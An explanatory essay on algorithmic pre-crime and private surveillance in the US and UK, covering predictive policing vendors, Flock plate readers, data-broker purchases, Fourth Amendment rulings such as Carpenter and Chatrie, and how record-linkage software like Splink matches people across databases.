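# Algorithmic Pre-Crime and Private Surveillance: How People Are Flagged, and the Civil-Liberties Objections

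## What algorithmic pre-crime is and who builds the tools

Pre-crime is action against a person because of an offence they are predicted to commit, rather than one they have already committed or attempted. The action may be a roadside stop, repeated police visits to the family home, a place on a watchlist or an arrest. Pre-crime is algorithmic when software helps select the people. A program searches records on many people and produces a flag, which is an output that singles out a person, vehicle or account for attention. Somebody with power over the person concerned then acts on the flag. Police forces, border agencies and private companies all run systems that can work this way. Hardly any of them use the word pre-crime, which is mostly used by their critics.

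### A word from science fiction

Philip K. Dick coined the word "precrime" in "The Minority Report", a 1956 story about a police division of that name. Three mutants foresee crimes, and officers arrest the future culprits before they can act. The division's own head, John Anderton, admits the objection to this when he says, "We're taking in individuals who have broken no law."

Lucia Zedner, a criminologist at Oxford, did much to bring the term into academic use. In *Pre-crime and post-criminology?* (2007), she described a move from treating crime as a wrong that the state answers afterwards to treating it as a risk that the authorities act on in advance, with companies selling security for profit. She granted that the contrast oversimplifies. In *Pre-crime and pre-punishment* (2010), she was uneasy about how freely people had taken up the word, and warned that to speak of pre-crime at all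 is to label as criminal something that has not happened and may never happen. She complained that politicians had come to talk of future crime as if it were settled. Even in Dick's story the future is open, since the title refers to one mutant's dissent from the other two.

Criminal law mostly looked backward, but *Future threat*, an article on counter-terrorism law, points out that attempted murder and conspiracy to murder were long-standing exceptions. Newer statutes go further, and Zedner's examples include a British terrorism offence of 2006 that covers any conduct in preparation for an attack and carries a maximum sentence of life. Buying a map or a railway timetable can be enough if done with the required intent. But a prosecutor in such a case must still prove something about the defendant. Software adds a statistical score that rests largely on what other people with similar records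 went on to do, and it can produce one for everybody in a database.

Campaigners often use "pre-crime" more broadly. In its British campaign *End Pre-Crime*, Open Rights Group applies the term to predictive software, facial recognition, police gang databases and Prevent, the government's counter-radicalisation programme. This broader use includes tools that don't predict anything, such as cameras that match faces to a list of people the police already want. There may still be strong objections to those cameras on other grounds.

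### Predicting places, predicting people, and searching records

The usual classification of predictive methods comes from a 2013 guide by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. According to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026), the guide sorted these methods into four groups. The first three forecast where and when crimes will occur, who will offend, and who will become a victim. The fourth is used to identify who committed a past crime.

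The first group is place-based prediction. It extends "hot spots" policing, which concentrates patrols on the few places where crime clusters. R Street Institute, a US think tank, counts hot spots policing among the best-supported ideas in criminology. PredPol, for years the best-known place-based product, adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks and gave officers maps of where to patrol. Residents of a marked block may well see more police, but the forecast doesn't identify any individual.

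Person-based prediction estimates which individuals will commit or suffer crime. Its output is a name, often with a score or rank, so it leads much more directly to pre-crime. Spitler's *Fighting Pre-Crime?* describes a Florida case in which a sheriff's program used school records, among other data, to mark a boy as likely to break the law. Officers then came to his parents' home unannounced, sometimes several times a day, until the family moved away.

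Other tools only search or organise records. EMSOU's *Police pilot advanced data platform to tackle serious and organised crime* (2025) describes a Palantir product that the unit, which serves police forces in the English East Midlands, is testing. It gives officers a "single, unified view of data" they would otherwise gather by hand. A Palantir spokesman, quoted in Liberty Investigates' *UK police working with controversial tech giant Palantir on real-time surveillance network*, said that the software "simply organises that data". Yet he also said that, in little more than a week of use, it helped Bedfordshire Police identify over 120 young people at risk of abuse or exploitation. His description leaves unclear whether the program brought up files in which somebody had already noted a concern, which is search, or combined weaker signs into an estimate of who would come to harm, which is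 person-based prediction, of victims instead of offenders.

A single product can therefore fall on both sides of the boundary. A search tool also influences suspicion without scoring anyone, because it determines which connections an officer sees first. In *Die Vermessung des Verdachts* ("The Measurement of Suspicion"), Trapp (2026) asks what changes in German policing when software increasingly influences what the state sees at all and where it directs its attention.

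### Rise, retreat and return

Predictive policing took off in the United States in the late 2000s, when William Bratton, then chief of police in Los Angeles, began working with federal officials on forecasting crime. Supporters hoped that algorithms would find patterns that analysts missed and deploy officers more objectively than departments did when they relied on habit or instinct. The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the Justice Department, paid seven agencies to develop models in 2009. In 2011 it backed trials in Chicago and in Shreveport, Louisiana. RAND evaluated both trials and found no statistically significant fall in crime in Shreveport.

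Some police departments began dropping predictive tools around 2019. Los Angeles cancelled its predictive project with Palantir that year after accusations that it entrenched racism and did not reduce crime, according to *UK police forces dodge questions on Palantir* by the British campaign group Good Law Project. Chicago gave up its list of high-risk people at about the same time. PredPol renamed itself Geolitica and shut down at the end of 2023. But police interest outlasted these failed products and programs. Spitler, writing in early 2026, finds that forces from Argentina to Germany are still buying predictive tools.

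By 2025 governments were again starting projects of their own. That spring, Open Rights Group was campaigning against a British government project to predict who was most likely to kill, using sensitive data on hundreds of thousands of people. In September 2026 Techdirt, on its *predictive policing* page, relayed a finding by the news site 404 Media that the US Border Patrol runs "predictive policing units" that analyse Americans' financial activity and other data, then suggest to local police which drivers to pull over. The programs of the 2010s relied mainly on police records, whereas bank data also covers people who have never met a police officer.

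### Three kinds of builder

Analysis software companies sell programs that join, search and rank records. The largest is Palantir, founded in 2003 with early money from the CIA's venture fund, which had revenue of about $4.5 billion in 2025. Its main product for police and intelligence work is Gotham. A second platform, Foundry, is being trialled in the East Midlands. In a response to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Palantir said that it provides no surveillance or data collection tools, is not a data broker, and works only on information its customers can already access.

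Other companies sell the information itself, or the devices that collect it. Flock Safety is best known for plate readers, cameras that record number plates with the time and place so that police can later search a vehicle's trips. Small communities sign these contracts too. Kennedy's *Palantir Technologies*, a set of posts on his local news blog, describes how officials in Scarsdale, a wealthy suburb of New York, signed a $2.1 million deal with Flock that fell through after residents protested. Data brokers gather personal data from many sources and sell it. LexisNexis, one of the biggest, offers police a product called Accurint, which lets them search millions of court filings, licences, addresses and phone numbers.

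The newest builders are the developers of large language models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Their models can read free text like officers' notes, chat logs and social media posts, which older scoring programs handled badly. Unlike the other builders, these companies also have a very large number of users of their own, who type private thoughts into their products. The companies monitor those conversations, report some users to the police and watch some of their critics.

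In practice, the three groups' products are used together. New Orleans let Palantir use the city's law-enforcement account for Accurint in 2013, so a broker's files went into an analysis firm's software. Fortune's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was 'never a sense'…* (2026) describes Palantir as the Pentagon's main channel to Claude, Anthropic's model. A company can therefore truthfully say that it does not collect data, or does not flag anyone, even when its product is part of a system that does both.

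### The dispute over the label

Civil-liberties groups call Palantir's police software predictive policing. Alex Karp, the company's chief executive, rejects that label and describes the software as an analytical tool that needs human judgment. He said in 2022 that Palantir would be very good at building tools to predict crimes but would not do it. Some accounts contradict him. MPR News' *How Palantir, the secretive tech company, is rising in the Trump era* (2025) describes the Los Angeles police as relying on Palantir's "predictive policing" tools to forecast crime, and Spitler writes that the company sold the latest version of its Gotham software with assurances that it could pinpoint likely crime locations. Neither account explains what the software computed.

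New Orleans is the better test because both sides have described the work there in detail. Type Investigations (2018) treated the program, which began in 2012, as Palantir's first known venture into predictive policing. FlowingData's *Predictive policing algorithms used secretly in New Orleans* (2018), which quotes the same reporting by Ali Winston for The Verge, adds that Palantir received free access to the city's criminal and non-criminal data to train its crime-forecasting software. Palantir's denial appears in *Right of Reply Responses* (2026), published by the British health charity Medact. The company says that it worked for the mayor's office and not the police, that the project was philanthropic and supported the city's efforts to reduce murder, and that its software "was not used for predictive policing efforts".

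Most of that reply concerns the customer and the motive, neither of which settles the matter. A city that wants to offer help to the people most likely to shoot or be shot has to estimate who they are, and that estimate is person-based prediction whether a social worker or a detective receives the list. It becomes pre-crime only if someone then acts against the people on the list. Palantir's flat denial still conflicts with the reporting on crime forecasting.

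Palantir also supplies a tool called ELITE to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US deportation agency. In a letter to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, Palantir (2026) says that ELITE finds the likely addresses of specific people, such as those with final orders of removal or serious criminal charges. By this account, ELITE locates people the agency already has a reason to seek and does not predict crime. Palantir also denies that it is building a master database. EFF replies that it never alleged a single database. Its concern is that ICE agents can query many databases through one interface, so that for the agent, keeping them separate can be "a distinction without a difference".

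The same platform can retrieve a single file or rank a thousand names, so "predictive policing" describes a use better than a product. Karp's point about human judgment is persuasive where officers examine flags and reject the weak ones. Finding out how often they do this requires looking at police practice, because the software's design doesn't show it.

### What US law asks of an officer, and of a company

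Under US law, an officer needs reasonable suspicion to stop someone briefly. The officer must be able to point to specific facts, not just a hunch, suggesting that this particular person is involved in a crime or about to be. An arrest requires probable cause, a higher standard that is met when the facts would lead a reasonable person to believe that the suspect has committed a crime or is committing one. Courts have declined to put a percentage on either standard.

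Defenders of prediction can fairly point out that the lower standard already lets police act on what they expect someone to do. In *Terry v. Ohio*, the 1968 case that established it, a detective watched men walk back and forth past a shop window, peering in, and concluded that they were planning a robbery. The Supreme Court upheld the stop and the search for weapons that followed. But the detective relied on what he saw the men doing, and whether a score can replace such facts is a harder question. Police can often avoid that question on the road, because even a minor traffic violation justifies a stop, whatever the officer's real motive. If a program has flagged a driver, police can stop him for failing to signal. Techdirt describes the Border Patrol stops as pretexts of this kind.

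Both standards come from the Fourth Amendment. The US Constitution binds governments, and it restricts a company only if the company is acting as the government's agent. Otherwise, a company needs no suspicion to scan its users' messages, rank its customers, close an account or give a name to the police, although statutes and its own terms of service may limit what it does. Police who receive a name still need the usual grounds to stop or arrest anyone.

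### From record to challenge

A prediction reaches a person in five stages, and the objections change along the way.

1. Data: agencies and companies collect records of arrests, journeys, purchases and speech. The privacy objection begins here, before anyone is a suspect.
2. Linkage: software decides which entries in different databases refer to the same person and joins them. A wrong match gives one person another's history.
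3. Flag: a score, a network of contacts, an unusual trip or a worrying message singles somebody out. Error rates matter most at this point, and so does the question of whether lawful dissent can set off the alarm.
4. Action: an officer stops, visits or arrests the person, or a company closes the account and calls the police.
5. Challenge: the person tries to learn the reason and contest it, which is difficult for someone who does not know that a flag exists.

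## The data the tools draw on, and the privacy objection

Predictive software mostly reuses records that were created for other purposes. An officer logs an arrest, a bank logs a payment, and a weather app logs a phone's location so that advertisers can reach its owner. The police already own some of these records, and they can demand, buy or ask for the rest. US law treats these routes differently, so the police may need a judge's approval to get information about a person from one company but be able to buy the same information from another.

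### Files the government already holds

An arrest record includes the person's name, date of birth and fingerprints, along with the charge, arrest date and arresting agency. It should also include the outcome, but courts and prosecutors often fail to report it, so a dropped case can still look unresolved years later. Police can search these records without anyone's permission because they created them.

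Stop records cover many more people, since officers stop many people they never arrest. After questioning someone on the street, an officer may fill in a field interview card that notes the person's companions, car, tattoos and supposed gang. New York police recorded more than 685,000 stops in 2011, and nearly nine in ten ended without an arrest or a summons. A 2010 state law barred the force from keeping an electronic record of the names of people it stopped and let go. Where no such law exists, the record of an innocent person's stop can remain on file and later count as a previous contact with the police.

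Benefit agencies have records of where people live, who lives with them and what they earn. Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, also holds medical claims. The Privacy Act of 1974 limits how federal agencies share such records with each other, but it lets a law-enforcement agency request them in writing. In June 2025 federal officials gave data on millions of Medicaid enrollees to the Department of Homeland Security, and a group of states sued.

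Tax files have stronger protection. Someone investigating an ordinary crime usually needs a judge's order to see a tax return, which lists employers, dependants and bank interest. Federal law makes it easier to get only a name and address, and in April 2025 the Treasury relied on that provision when it agreed to help immigration officers find people. A federal judge blocked the handovers that November, finding that the IRS had probably broken the law.

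People cannot easily refuse to supply these details, since they need to give an address to get benefits and commit an offence if they don't file a tax return. The privacy objection is that they gave the information for one purpose, under compulsion or close to it, and an agency with the power to arrest them now uses it for another.

### Plate readers and Flock's shared network

According to BGR's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates*, Flock's plate readers record a vehicle's make, body type, colour and damage as well as its plate number, the place and the time, so police can look for a dented white van without knowing its number. *What We Know*, an analysis for the Pew Research Center (Seets, 2026), traces plate readers to British terrorism investigations of the mid-1970s. Flock is now the leading supplier in the United States.

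Flock does not publish a list of its cameras, so outside counts depend largely on volunteers who map the ones they see. SlashGear's *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US?* (2026) reported that one such map held 133,607 plate readers in August 2026, about 110,000 of them Flock's. *Flock’s Camera Count Was Roughly Right* (2026), from DeFlock The USA, a campaign site opposed to the company, used a researcher's dataset and found 123,638 cameras in service, close to Flock's own figure. It explained that a much-repeated higher total included devices Flock never built. At the monthly volume reported in the site's *20 Billion Scans a Month* (2026), each of those 123,638 cameras would average about 5,400 scans a day.

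According to Flock Safety, a town that buys its cameras owns the pictures, and the town's administrator chooses which other police agencies may search them. A driver's privacy therefore depends on the settings of every town along the route. In May 2025, officers in Texas searched 83,000 cameras across the country for a woman who they said had given herself an abortion. The search included cameras in Washington and Illinois, where abortion is legal (Sanders, 2026, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*). The local sheriff said that her family feared she would bleed to death and that officers only wanted to get her to a hospital.

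Flock Safety says that it does not compile a national database or sell customer data, and that only customers decide who sees their records. EFF's reply to Palantir also applies to the first claim, since officers in Texas could query 83,000 cameras in one search. The claim about customers' control is open to doubt because, as Stanley (2025), who works on privacy at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), reported, Flock's default contract with police departments gives the company a licence to share plate data. He also wrote that data from the network had reached ICE, while Flock says that ICE has no direct access. Both can be true, because a local officer with an account can run a search and pass on the result.

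Many of the cameras belong to schools, businesses, housing associations and places of worship, which buy them from Flock. These customers may share their footage with police but cannot see police data in return. Federal agencies also have their own plate readers, including a Border Patrol system that reportedly feeds an algorithm that looks for suspicious driving, according to a letter from Senator Markey's office (2025).

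### Phone location, bank records and public posts

Many free phone apps contain advertising code that sends out the phone's position. Each entry holds a latitude and longitude, a time, and an advertising identifier, a long number that marks the phone. It contains no name, but the owner of a phone that spends its nights at one house and its weekdays at one office is easy to identify. Brokers collect these entries from thousands of apps and sell access. A Virginia company called Venntel sold such data to immigration and border agencies. Another company, Fog Data Science, offered local police a search tool for less than $10,000 a year. An officer can draw a shape on a map to see which phones were inside it, or trace one phone's movements back several months. In 2023 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that three of its agencies had bought phone-location data without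 completing the privacy reviews that the law required.

Bank records show the date, the amount and the other party to each payment. Police can get them with a subpoena, a written demand that usually requires neither a judge's approval nor probable cause. Banks must also report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury and file a suspicious activity report when a payment looks like it might involve a crime. They filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, and the law forbids them to tell the customer. Agencies across the country can search the database of reports. A suspicious activity report is a kind of flag, which a bank employee or the bank's software raises before any police officer takes an interest.

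Scraped posts are public messages that software has copied in bulk, along with the account name, time, pictures and replies. An officer may read public posts like anybody else, but vendors sell searchable collections of posts from many platforms, which are more useful and can still contain a message after its author has deleted it. Companies that sell face recognition gather photographs in much the same way. The platforms' terms generally forbid scraping, but those terms are a contract between companies, and the person who wrote the post has little power to enforce them.

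### How a purchase avoids a warrant

To make a phone company disclose where a particular phone has been for the past month, detectives need a warrant, which means persuading a judge that there is probable cause and describing what they are looking for. They can buy the same phone's movements from a broker without one. Government lawyers reason that the Fourth Amendment restricts searches and seizures, and that a willing sale is neither. On this view, a company that may sell its records to an advertiser may also sell them to the police. A 1986 federal statute bars phone and email companies from giving customer records to the government without legal process, but it predates the trade in phone location data and does not cover most brokers.

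Government agencies commonly buy private data. Tokson (2024), in *Government Purchases of Private Data*, found buyers ranging from the Department of Homeland Security to local police departments. Some officials had concluded that the Fourth Amendment governs these purchases, but most had decided that buying the data was a valid way around it. In The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026), Jason Koebler, a co-founder of 404 Media, called the practice "a way to sidestep warrant requirements."

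Purchased data suits prediction especially well. A warrant authorizes a search for evidence of a particular crime, so it covers a limited place and period. A program to identify future offenders needs records on everybody, including the great majority who have done nothing. No judge could find probable cause for collecting all of those records, but an agency can get them by subscribing to a data broker's service.

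### Facts shared with a company

The legal basis for much of this is the third-party doctrine, the rule that people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to someone else. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) traces it to two cases. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), investigators obtained a man's cheques and deposit slips from his bank. The Court held that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them, because he had voluntarily given the information to the bank and taken the risk that the bank would pass it on. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to the numbers a person dials, which the telephone company must receive to connect the call.

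The rule makes sense for a secret told to a friend, who may repeat it, but it is harder to defend for bank records, because few adults can do without an account. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who would abandon the rule, asked whether anyone seriously thinks that most Americans expect no privacy in records held by their banks, pharmacists and doctors. Justice Samuel Alito, who would keep it, answered that a bank is a party to the transactions it records and keeps the records for its own business, rather than merely storing a customer's papers.

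Both cases also concerned a narrow kind of record. In the 1970s, police who obtained someone's cheques learned only what the cheques showed. Today phones, cards, cars and websites all leave records with third parties, so a rule that removes protection from each kind of record leaves nearly everything a person does unprotected.

### From harmless facts to a whole life

Critics answer the third-party doctrine with what lawyers call the mosaic argument, that facts which reveal nothing individually can reveal a great deal together. One trip to a pharmacy is trivial, but a month of someone's movements may reveal an illness, a love affair, a religion and a second job. On this argument, the police can invade someone's privacy by assembling facts even if each one was open to view.

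A federal appeals court adopted the argument in 2010 in a case about a GPS device that investigators had attached to a car for 28 days. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Supreme Court ruled against the government in the same case because officers had trespassed on the car. Five justices also agreed that tracking of this length invades a reasonable expectation of privacy, even though every journey was on public roads. Justice Alito, writing for four of the five, reasoned that following a car for weeks had always been so difficult and costly that people could count on the police not doing it.

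*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) extended this to records that a company holds. Detectives investigating robberies of Radio Shack shops had obtained, without a warrant, Timothy Carpenter's cell-site records, which show the mast his phone connected to. The records located him an average of 101 times a day, to within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles. The Court held that getting seven days of such records was a search. It refused to apply the third-party doctrine because location records are far more revealing than dialled numbers and people do not really choose to share them. Phones make the records automatically, it reasoned, and modern life is hardly possible without a phone.

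Under the mosaic argument, nobody can say how much data must be combined before collecting it counts as a search. The justices in *Carpenter* left open whether obtaining fewer than seven days of location records would count. An officer who wants two days of records, or two hours, needs to know whether that is a search before asking for them.

### What the Supreme Court decided in Chatrie

In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Cameras showed him apparently talking on a phone, and the police had no other lead. They obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to say which phones were in a given area at a given time. For users who had switched on Location History, Google recorded a position about every two minutes. Google first gave the police anonymous data on 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union in the hour around the robbery.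 Officers picked nine, and Google supplied two hours of their movements inside and outside that radius. Officers then picked three, and Google named them, including Okello Chatrie.

On 29 June 2026 six of the nine justices agreed that the police had conducted a Fourth Amendment search. Kagan wrote for five of them, and Gorsuch reached the same result by treating the location data as Chatrie's property. The government had argued that two hours of location data was too little to reveal much about anyone. Kagan replied that a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally takes less time, and that the police in the Court's leading wiretap case had recorded only 18 minutes.

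Her other answer, which goes further, is that officers could choose any two hours from a record of everywhere the user had been, so the small size of the extract put no real limit on their power. This fills the gap in the mosaic argument, because if the danger lies in what the police are able to look up, a court does not have to count how many pieces of data they took.

The ruling did not free Chatrie or forbid geofence warrants. The police had a warrant, and the justices sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, to decide whether each step of the warrant was specific enough and supported by probable cause. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson thought at least the last two steps failed. She noted that officers had first asked for further data on all 19 users, and cut the list only because Google insisted. A former magistrate judge and a group of law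 professors have since urged the Fourth Circuit to find the warrant too broad, according to Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants*. Even if the court agrees, Chatrie may lose, because courts can admit evidence that officers gathered in good faith under a faulty warrant. Google says it can no longer answer such warrants for Location History, because in July 2025 it moved the records from its servers to users' devices.

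In his dissent, Alito asks why phone location should get protection when bank records get none. Card payments can show which church people give to and whether they see a psychiatrist, and living without a card is nearly as hard as living without a phone. The majority did not overrule *Miller* or explain how to decide which records are protected. Alito's comparison could support protecting both kinds of record or neither. Of the two, the law currently protects only phone location, so a government program that scores people on their spending faces a much smaller constitutional obstacle than one that scores them on their phone's movements.

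### Plate readers in court

*Chatrie* concerned phones, which people carry into homes and clinics, whereas plate readers record only vehicles on roads, and do so much less often. The table lists the main plate-reader rulings alongside the Supreme Court's tracking cases.

| Case | Method | What the police could see | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Knotts* (1983) | Radio beeper in a car | One journey, with officers following | No search |
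| *Jones* (2012) | GPS device on a car | 28 days of driving | Search, by trespass; five justices also found a privacy invasion |
| *Carpenter* (2018) | Cell-site records | Seven days, about 101 positions a day | Search |
| *Chatrie* (2026) | Google Location History | Two hours, a position about every two minutes | Search |
| Norfolk (January 2026) | Flock cameras | One plaintiff's car 475 times in four and a half months | No search; plaintiffs appealed |
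| Oklahoma (October 2026) | Flock cameras | More than 50 sightings in a month, in several states | Search |
| Alabama (November 2026) | Flock cameras | Single sightings on public roads | No search |

In the Norfolk case, two residents of the Virginia city, Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, sued to stop its use of Flock cameras. The count of how often the cameras photographed Schmidt's car comes from the local public broadcaster, WHRO (2026), and averages three or four pictures a day. The trial judge ruled for the city because its cameras did not capture the whole of a person's movements, as the Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* explains. Flock called the decision a "clear and definitive legal win" in *Federal Court Confirms License Plate Readers Are Constitutional* (2026). But the court answered "not today" to what was in effect the question of whether the cameras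 had become too intrusive, which leaves room for a different answer once a city has more of them.

The plaintiffs' lawyers took the case to the Fourth Circuit in April with their *Opening Brief of Appellants* (Soyfer and Frommer, 2026). The ACLU's *Schmidt v. Norfolk* describes a supporting brief in which the ACLU and EFF stress that plate readers pool the movements of people not suspected of anything. Both briefs predate *Chatrie*, a ruling that weakens the trial judge's reasoning. If obtaining two hours of phone data can be a search, the fact that the police saw only part of someone's movements is no longer enough to show that no search took place.

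In the Oklahoma case, a deputy looked up a car on the highway for no apparent reason except its California plate, and received a month of records of its travels. Judge Sara Hill threw out the evidence and called the system "indiscriminate mass surveillance". The following month, Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama found her reasoning unpersuasive. He relied on the rule from *Knotts* that drivers on public roads have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements from one place to another. He wrote that a Flock record is a snapshot of a car at one moment, and that courts must not speculate about what the network may become.

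Lewis gives the usual public-roads reply, and *Chatrie* offers it some support. Kagan distinguished *Knotts* partly because the beeper had followed a car only on public roads, whereas a phone goes indoors. The reply seems right for a single sighting, since any passer-by could have seen the car. It is much weaker for a search of the archive, because no passer-by remembers where a stranger's car was on fifty occasions. The five justices in *Jones* were also concerned with driving on public roads. Kagan also wrote that a search is lawful or unlawful when it starts, whatever it turns up, and the Oklahoma deputy could not have known beforehand whether the system would return one sighting or fifty.

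Orin Kerr, a Fourth Amendment scholar whose lecture appears in Stanford Law School's *Flock Cameras Divide the Courts* (2026), thinks judges have only two coherent choices. They can treat every search of plate data from public roads as a Fourth Amendment search, or they can treat none that way. A rule based on the number of cameras would encourage towns to stay just under the limit. A rule against combining data would be hard to apply because good detectives have always connected facts. Kerr expects courts to divide sharply.

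Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, reads recent federal and state cases as a sign that the practice is unconstitutional, while Flock says the great weight of legal authority supports its position. Appeals court rulings will have more influence than those of either trial judge. The Fifth Circuit heard argument on the question in the autumn of 2026. Bilyk (2026), in *Chicago appeals court to weigh in on fate of IL license plate*, reported that a challenge to Illinois's cameras went before the federal appeals court in Chicago in September.

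### Purchases after Chatrie, and the bills to stop them

The Supreme Court has not ruled on bought data. In both *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, the police compelled a company to hand records over, and Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* (2026) points out that courts have yet to decide squarely whether the Constitution treats a purchase the same way. *Chatrie* gives the critics some support, because Kagan wrote that people who do ordinary things on their phones do not share their private information in a way that lets companies pass it freely to the government. If users still have a privacy interest in their data after an app collects it, it is hard to see why a government purchase should end that interest.

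The government's best answer combines two arguments. The first is that a broker who gathers data for advertisers is not acting as the state's agent. This has real legal force, and a court could accept it without contradicting anything the justices have said. The second is that anyone with the money, including a foreign government, can buy the same data, so it would be odd if only the police could not. This is a better argument for closing the whole market than for letting the police use it.

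Congress could settle the matter by passing the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would bar police and intelligence agencies from buying records that they would otherwise need legal process to obtain. The House of Representatives passed it in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, over the objections of the Biden administration, which said it would deny American agencies data that their adversaries could still buy. The Senate never voted on the bill, and it lapsed when that Congress ended. Criminal Legal News, writing after *Chatrie*, still describes the loophole as open and enormously useful to federal agencies. In 2025, Montana became the first state to require its police to get a warrant or similar authority for sensitive data that they might otherwise buy.

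Newer federal bills address the cameras. Seets notes that some members of Congress, including the Republican senator Josh Hawley, want to regulate plate readers more tightly, while others, including Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders on the left, want to ban them. These bills would not affect phone location or spending data. The purchase bill would do little to stop a town from sharing its own cameras' pictures with other police forces for free.

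### When reading the data costs nothing

Alito argued in *Jones* that the cost of following people used to protect them. Cheap sensors removed that cost, but someone still had to look at what they gathered. At one second per scan, a person would need more than 600 years to look through one month of Flock's scans. Much of the data that agencies collected did no harm because nobody ever read it.

Large language models take away this second protection. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued that AI makes wider collection more attractive, because records that were once too numerous to sort could be "transcribed, interpreted, and triangulated" into a picture of each citizen. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *The age of spying*, adds that even if the government collects nothing new, it can now make better use of the data it already has. He borrows a distinction from Zoe Hitzig, a former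 OpenAI researcher, between surveillance, which tracks what people do, and spying, which works out what they think and intend. He also cites reporting in The Atlantic that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude on data that could include Americans' movements, card payments and search queries. Anthropic's refusal to allow domestic surveillance was part of its dispute with the department.

The argument applies to some records much more than others. Plate data already comes as rows of numbers, places and times, which ordinary database software could search long before language models existed. Language models make a much bigger difference for messages, posts, photographs and officers' notes, which are the records that show people's opinions and state of mind.

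Yank-Jacobs is less convincing on how much these systems can infer. His examples include a program that estimated age, sex and heart risk from pictures of the retina. Those estimates could be checked against measurable facts, but a guess about whether somebody intends to commit a crime next month cannot be checked in the same way, and most people who write angry messages do not act on them. Even if a system misinterprets a private message, it has still intruded on the person's privacy, and that person may also have to answer a false suspicion.

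The ease of reading people's data also complicates the legal test, which depends on what privacy people reasonably expect. In a 2023 Pew poll that Yank-Jacobs quotes, 71% of Americans were concerned about how the government used their data, yet 61% doubted that anything they did would make a difference. If judges measured what people actually expect, each new form of monitoring would lower the standard for the next. Gorsuch complains that the Court has never said whether the test is about what people do expect or what they ought to expect. Only the second version could protect people who have given up expecting privacy.

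### Solved crimes and search logs

Police and vendors reply that the data solves crimes. In the *Chatrie* investigation, officers were stuck until Google's records led them to a suspect. According to Alito, the evidence that may have followed included a gun matching the one in the robbery, nearly $100,000 in bands with the teller's signature, and a confession. Tokson acknowledges studies suggesting that plate readers reduce car theft and help solve other crimes. Flock estimates that its cameras helped with more than a million investigations in 2025. This is weaker evidence, because Flock sells the cameras and counts cases in which they were of some help, without saying how many would have failed without them.

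But the benefit does not show that police should search without a warrant. They had one in *Chatrie*, and it worked. In an emergency they may search without one, an exception that the U.S. Supreme Court expressly kept. Nor does the benefit show that police need long archives. When Flock announced that it would cut its standard storage period from a month to a week, it said that roughly 90% of searches are already made within a week of the picture being taken, according to the ACLU's *Despite New Updates, Flock’s Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat*. Watford, a journalist at the news service Stateline, reports that existing customers can keep their old settings. The ACLU would prefer a storage period of 48 hours. Finding a stolen car or a fleeing robber is usually a matter of hours or days. Prediction gains most from a long archive, because software can hardly detect an unusual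 journey without a record of the usual ones, but the evidence about solved crimes does not show whether prediction works.

The companies also say that every search is logged. Flock Safety requires a user ID and a reason for each one and keeps the log permanently. This is better than many older police databases could offer and helps to catch abuse, but it does not prevent it. Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026) reports that an internal investigation found one officer had used the system more than 40 times to track a former partner. The log did not deter that officer, and a search entered with a false reason looks normal in the log. If a judge had to approve each search, the reason would be reviewed before the officer saw any data.

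Logs also help only against officers who break the rules, while many towns object to what the rules allow. Tokson counts more than 80 cities that have cancelled plate-reader contracts or let them expire. Some still want cameras. Denver dropped Flock in February 2026 and switched to a competitor, Axon, with new limits on how long it keeps the data and what it shares with federal authorities.

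## Joining records into one file on a person

An agency that has obtained a broker's files or another department's records must still work out which entries concern the same person. The databases rarely share an identity number, and one may list Jon Smith at an old flat while another lists Jonathan Smyth at a new house. Matching such entries is called record linkage, and it produces a single file drawn from several sources.

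### From raw entries to a match

The British Ministry of Justice's *Splink Master Record* gives an unusually full public account of how this works. It describes Splink, a program the ministry wrote to join records from criminal courts, prisons and probation. The process has five steps.

1. Cleaning: the program puts names in capitals, standardises punctuation, removes invalid postcodes and writes every birth date in the same format.
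2. Candidate pairs: one magistrates' court database holds 19.6 million records, which would make about 192 trillion pairs. Linkage programs therefore usually compare only records that already have something in common, such as a postcode or birth date. They never compare two records of the same person that fail this first test.
3. Comparison: the program checks each pair field by field, mainly on names, birth dates, addresses and sentence dates.
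4. Score: it combines the results into a probability that both records refer to one person.
5. Threshold: if the probability is above a set level, the program treats the two records as the same person.

Splink then groups the matching records into a cluster that represents one person. Clustering can spread a matching error. If record A matches B and B matches C, all three may end up under one identity even though A and C have little in common.

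### How the score works

Splink calculates its score with a rule that the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published in 1969. For each field, the rule needs two probabilities. The first, m, is the chance of seeing a given result if the records belong to the same person. The second, u, is the chance of seeing it if they belong to different people. As Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model* explains, m mostly reflects the quality of the data, since typing errors and house moves make true matches disagree, while u reflects coincidence. Each field multiplies the odds of a match by m/u:

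final odds = starting odds × (m/u for field 1) × (m/u for field 2) × …

Suppose police are looking for a man who appears once in a database of 10 million people. Before any comparison, the odds that a particular entry is his are about 1 to 10 million. The program finds an entry with his surname and birth date but a different address.

| Field | Result | m/u | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
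| Surname | Agrees | 0.95/0.001 | 950 |
| Birth date | Agrees | 0.97/0.00004 | 24,250 |
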